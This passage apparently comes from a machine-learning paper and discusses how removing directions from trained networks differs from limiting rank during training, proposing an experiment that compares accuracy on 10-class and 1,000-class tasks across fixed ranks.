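Removing directions from a trained network is simpler and leaves its training unchanged. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov did this with random projections, and Li and colleagues with the principal components of language models. Such tests show which directions a trained network uses, but not whether a low rank during training prevented the network from learning something.

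The clearest evidence that a lack of directions causes the harm would be accuracy that starts to fall at a higher rank on tasks that need more directions. Researchers could test this by training networks at several fixed ranks and measuring each one's accuracy at telling apart 10 classes and 1,000. If accuracy on both tasks starts to fall at the same rank, something else that changes with rank is the more likely cause.
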